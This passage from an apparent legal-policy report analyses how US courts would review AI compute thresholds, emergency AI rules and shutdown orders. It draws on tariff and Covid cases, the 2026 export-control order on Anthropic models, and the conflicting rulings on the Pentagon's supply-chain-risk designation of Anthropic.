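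*J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) went further and let the president set a tariff rate. Congress had authorised him to change tariffs by up to 50% to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the increase and introduced the phrase "intelligible principle". The case also supports letting an agency move a compute threshold within a fixed range.

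The draft rule for AI agents, with its 250-hour trigger, would give officials less discretion than the tariff law in *Field v. Clark* did, because the institute would measure a fact and the statute would set the duties. A developer would have a better chance of winning a case about the measurement than one about the officials' discretion. If the best estimate were 260 hours, with a confidence interval of 100 to 700, the developer could argue that nobody had shown the trigger was met. The statute can avoid this dispute by stating which estimate counts and how many tests must confirm it.

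### When officials stretch an older law

American courts are more suspicious when an agency claims a large new power under an old statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

The main 2026 ruling on this problem is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on 20 February. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the law doesn't authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected an exception to it for emergency laws. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. By the time of the ruling,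 the first tariffs had been in effect for about a year and the government had collected more than $100 billion.

Broad words in an emergency statute are therefore a weak basis for controlling AI. President Biden's reporting scheme for developers relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and might have faced this objection, but the government dropped the scheme before any court ruled on it. The doctrine would pose little threat to the AI Kill Switch Act, because Congress would have expressly authorised shutdown orders for AI systems.

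*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) makes relying on an old law riskier. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but now they must decide for themselves what it means. They still respect an agency's choice if Congress clearly left that decision to the agency. Congress could therefore write that an agency "shall set the threshold" after considering certain factors. If Congress leaves a term such as "advanced model" undefined, a judge may define it differently from the agency.

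### Emergency rules without prior comment

Federal agencies can skip the usual comment period for a new rule if they have "good cause", meaning that waiting would be impracticable or against the public interest. On 13 January 2022, the Supreme Court ruled on two Covid rules that agencies had issued without prior comment. It allowed a vaccination requirement for health workers and accepted that waiting for comments would have led to deaths that winter. But it blocked a rule requiring large employers to make staff get vaccinated or take weekly tests, because the law it relied on covered dangers at work, not public health in general.

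The rule for large employers had been out for only 69 days, and an appeals court had first suspended it the day after it was published. So an American emergency rule may never apply long enough to be useful, whereas the annulled EU rules did.

Agencies also can't skip public comment by citing an emergency they should have seen coming. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency had issued without prior comment to help an engine maker that couldn't meet a pollution standard that had been public for more than a decade. An agency that had watched AI hacking skills double every four months for two years might have similar trouble claiming surprise. Congress can reduce this risk by expressly allowing the agency to issue an interim rule and take comments afterwards.

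### Was the June 2026 order lawful?

No court decided whether the Commerce Department could lawfully require a licence for foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown points out several problems with the order. The models stay on Anthropic's servers, and customers receive only the answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department lacks it now.

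It's also unclear whether an AI model is "technology" under export law. The term covers information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the department's letter didn't identify one. The order also covered foreign nationals from every country, although the rule on military intelligence services applies only to certain countries.

The department's other legal basis allows interim controls on emerging technologies, but only those that officials have identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. If the department skipped that process, it may not have been allowed to use this power.

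The government also had good arguments. The statute expressly allows interim controls by letter, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department some factual basis to fear that foreign intelligence services would use them. Justice Kavanaugh noted in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

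Limits on judicial review may have protected the order even more. Congress exempted export controls from the usual rules on public comment and from ordinary judicial review of agency decisions. A challenger has to show a constitutional violation or a clear breach of the agency's powers. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said the second kind of claim is very narrow and requires showing that the agency violated a specific prohibition. A judge could therefore agree that remote access isn't an export and still uphold the order.

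A due process claim might have been more promising. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company give up wind farms near a navy site. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, but the judges held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic said the June letter gave no details of the threat, so it could have made a similar claim, but it chose to negotiate.

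Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It had lost access to Fable 5 because it employs developers in Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued no existing export classification covers access to models in the cloud. Legion also claimed that the order exceeded the government's authority under the export control statute and the emergency economic powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

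Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, and the question it raised remains open. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The government can often end such a case by withdrawing the order. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit dismissed an arms exporter's appeal after the State Department stopped refusing its licence applications. Legion might have been able to continue its case, though. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over being put on the No Fly List after the government took him off it, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose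 the controls on Anthropic. But few companies will pay for a lawsuit once they have their product back, so officials may never have to defend an order that lasts 18 days.

### Two rulings on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In a separate dispute, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes in early 2026. Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March, and won in California but lost in Washington, D.C.

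On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic's designation under a defence procurement law was illegal. The judge held that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government. The judge also held that they had denied it a fair hearing beforehand, gone beyond what the statute allowed and acted arbitrarily.

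The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The memo relied heavily on a claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models inside military systems, and the government later backed away from that claim. Days before the first of these actions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had suggested using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models, a step that made little sense if the models were dangerous.

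The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The majority found good reason for concern because the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once. It held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It considered the procedure fair because the department promptly explained its decision and then let Anthropic contest it.

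The courts disagreed partly because the two laws differ. The 2018 law requires a written finding that the action is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. It also lets an agency delay notice to the company in urgent national security cases. The courts interpreted similar facts differently, too. The California judge stressed that a refusal at a federal health agency involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The D.C. Circuit treated past refusals as a sign that Claude might not do what the military needed.

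Another dispute is about what the 2018 law means by a supply-chain risk. Its definition covers people who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, which is far from sabotage in the ordinary sense. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's own words point to different threats.

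On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court agrees to rehear the case.

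Even expedited court review is slow compared with AI progress. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April but agreed to speed up the case. The case still took 200 days from filing to judgment, long enough for the task horizon to triple. In refusing the suspension, the judges cited the danger of managing military purchases during an active conflict and considered the harm to one company relatively limited. A court might likewise refuse to suspend an emergency shutdown while a developer challenges it.

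### Which mechanisms are most exposed

No court has ruled on an updated AI threshold, a standby rule for AI or a shutdown order, so the following ranking is a judgement based on similar cases.

| Mechanism | Legal exposure | Most likely ground for a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| State capacity | Very low | A particular demand for information goes too far |
| Sunset clause | Very low | In the US, Congress keeps a veto that bypasses the president |
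| Standby rule | Low | Officials didn't show that the trigger was met |
| Delegated power over thresholds | Low to moderate | The change is essential, lacks evidence or has no clear standard |
| Emergency power written for AI | Moderate | The order is disproportionate or the company had no fair hearing |
| Emergency order under an older law | High, if a court reviews it | The law doesn't cover AI in this way |

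Careful drafting can make the middle three mechanisms less vulnerable in court. A stated standard answers a nondelegation challenge and gives EU judges a purpose against which to test a new number. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, suggest a purpose clause that limits updates to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk. They also recommend listing the data and criteria that the agency must consider. Such a list would help the agency show in court that it had considered every relevant factor, which the EU's expert committee failed to do for titanium dioxide.

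Required findings make officials write down their reasons before they act. The oil law was struck down in 1935 partly because it had no such requirement, and the government's case in California was weaker because officials gave their reasons too late. A law on emergency orders could borrow from the 2018 statute and require officials to explain why a milder measure, such as disabling one capability, wouldn't be enough.

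Officials can act first without denying a company a fair hearing if review follows promptly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if it endangered the public. The government had to answer an operator's request for temporary relief within five days, and a closure order expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act also gives the Secretary of Homeland Security five days to reply, but it treats silence as a refusal and sets no expiry date for orders. Adding the mining law's 30-day limit would make the bill easier to defend.

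An order that officials issue for an improper reason is unlawful even if the power behind it is well drafted. The California judge relied partly on officials' own statements, which showed that they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". Orders under a well-drafted power over dangerous models would have the same problem if officials used them to punish a critic.
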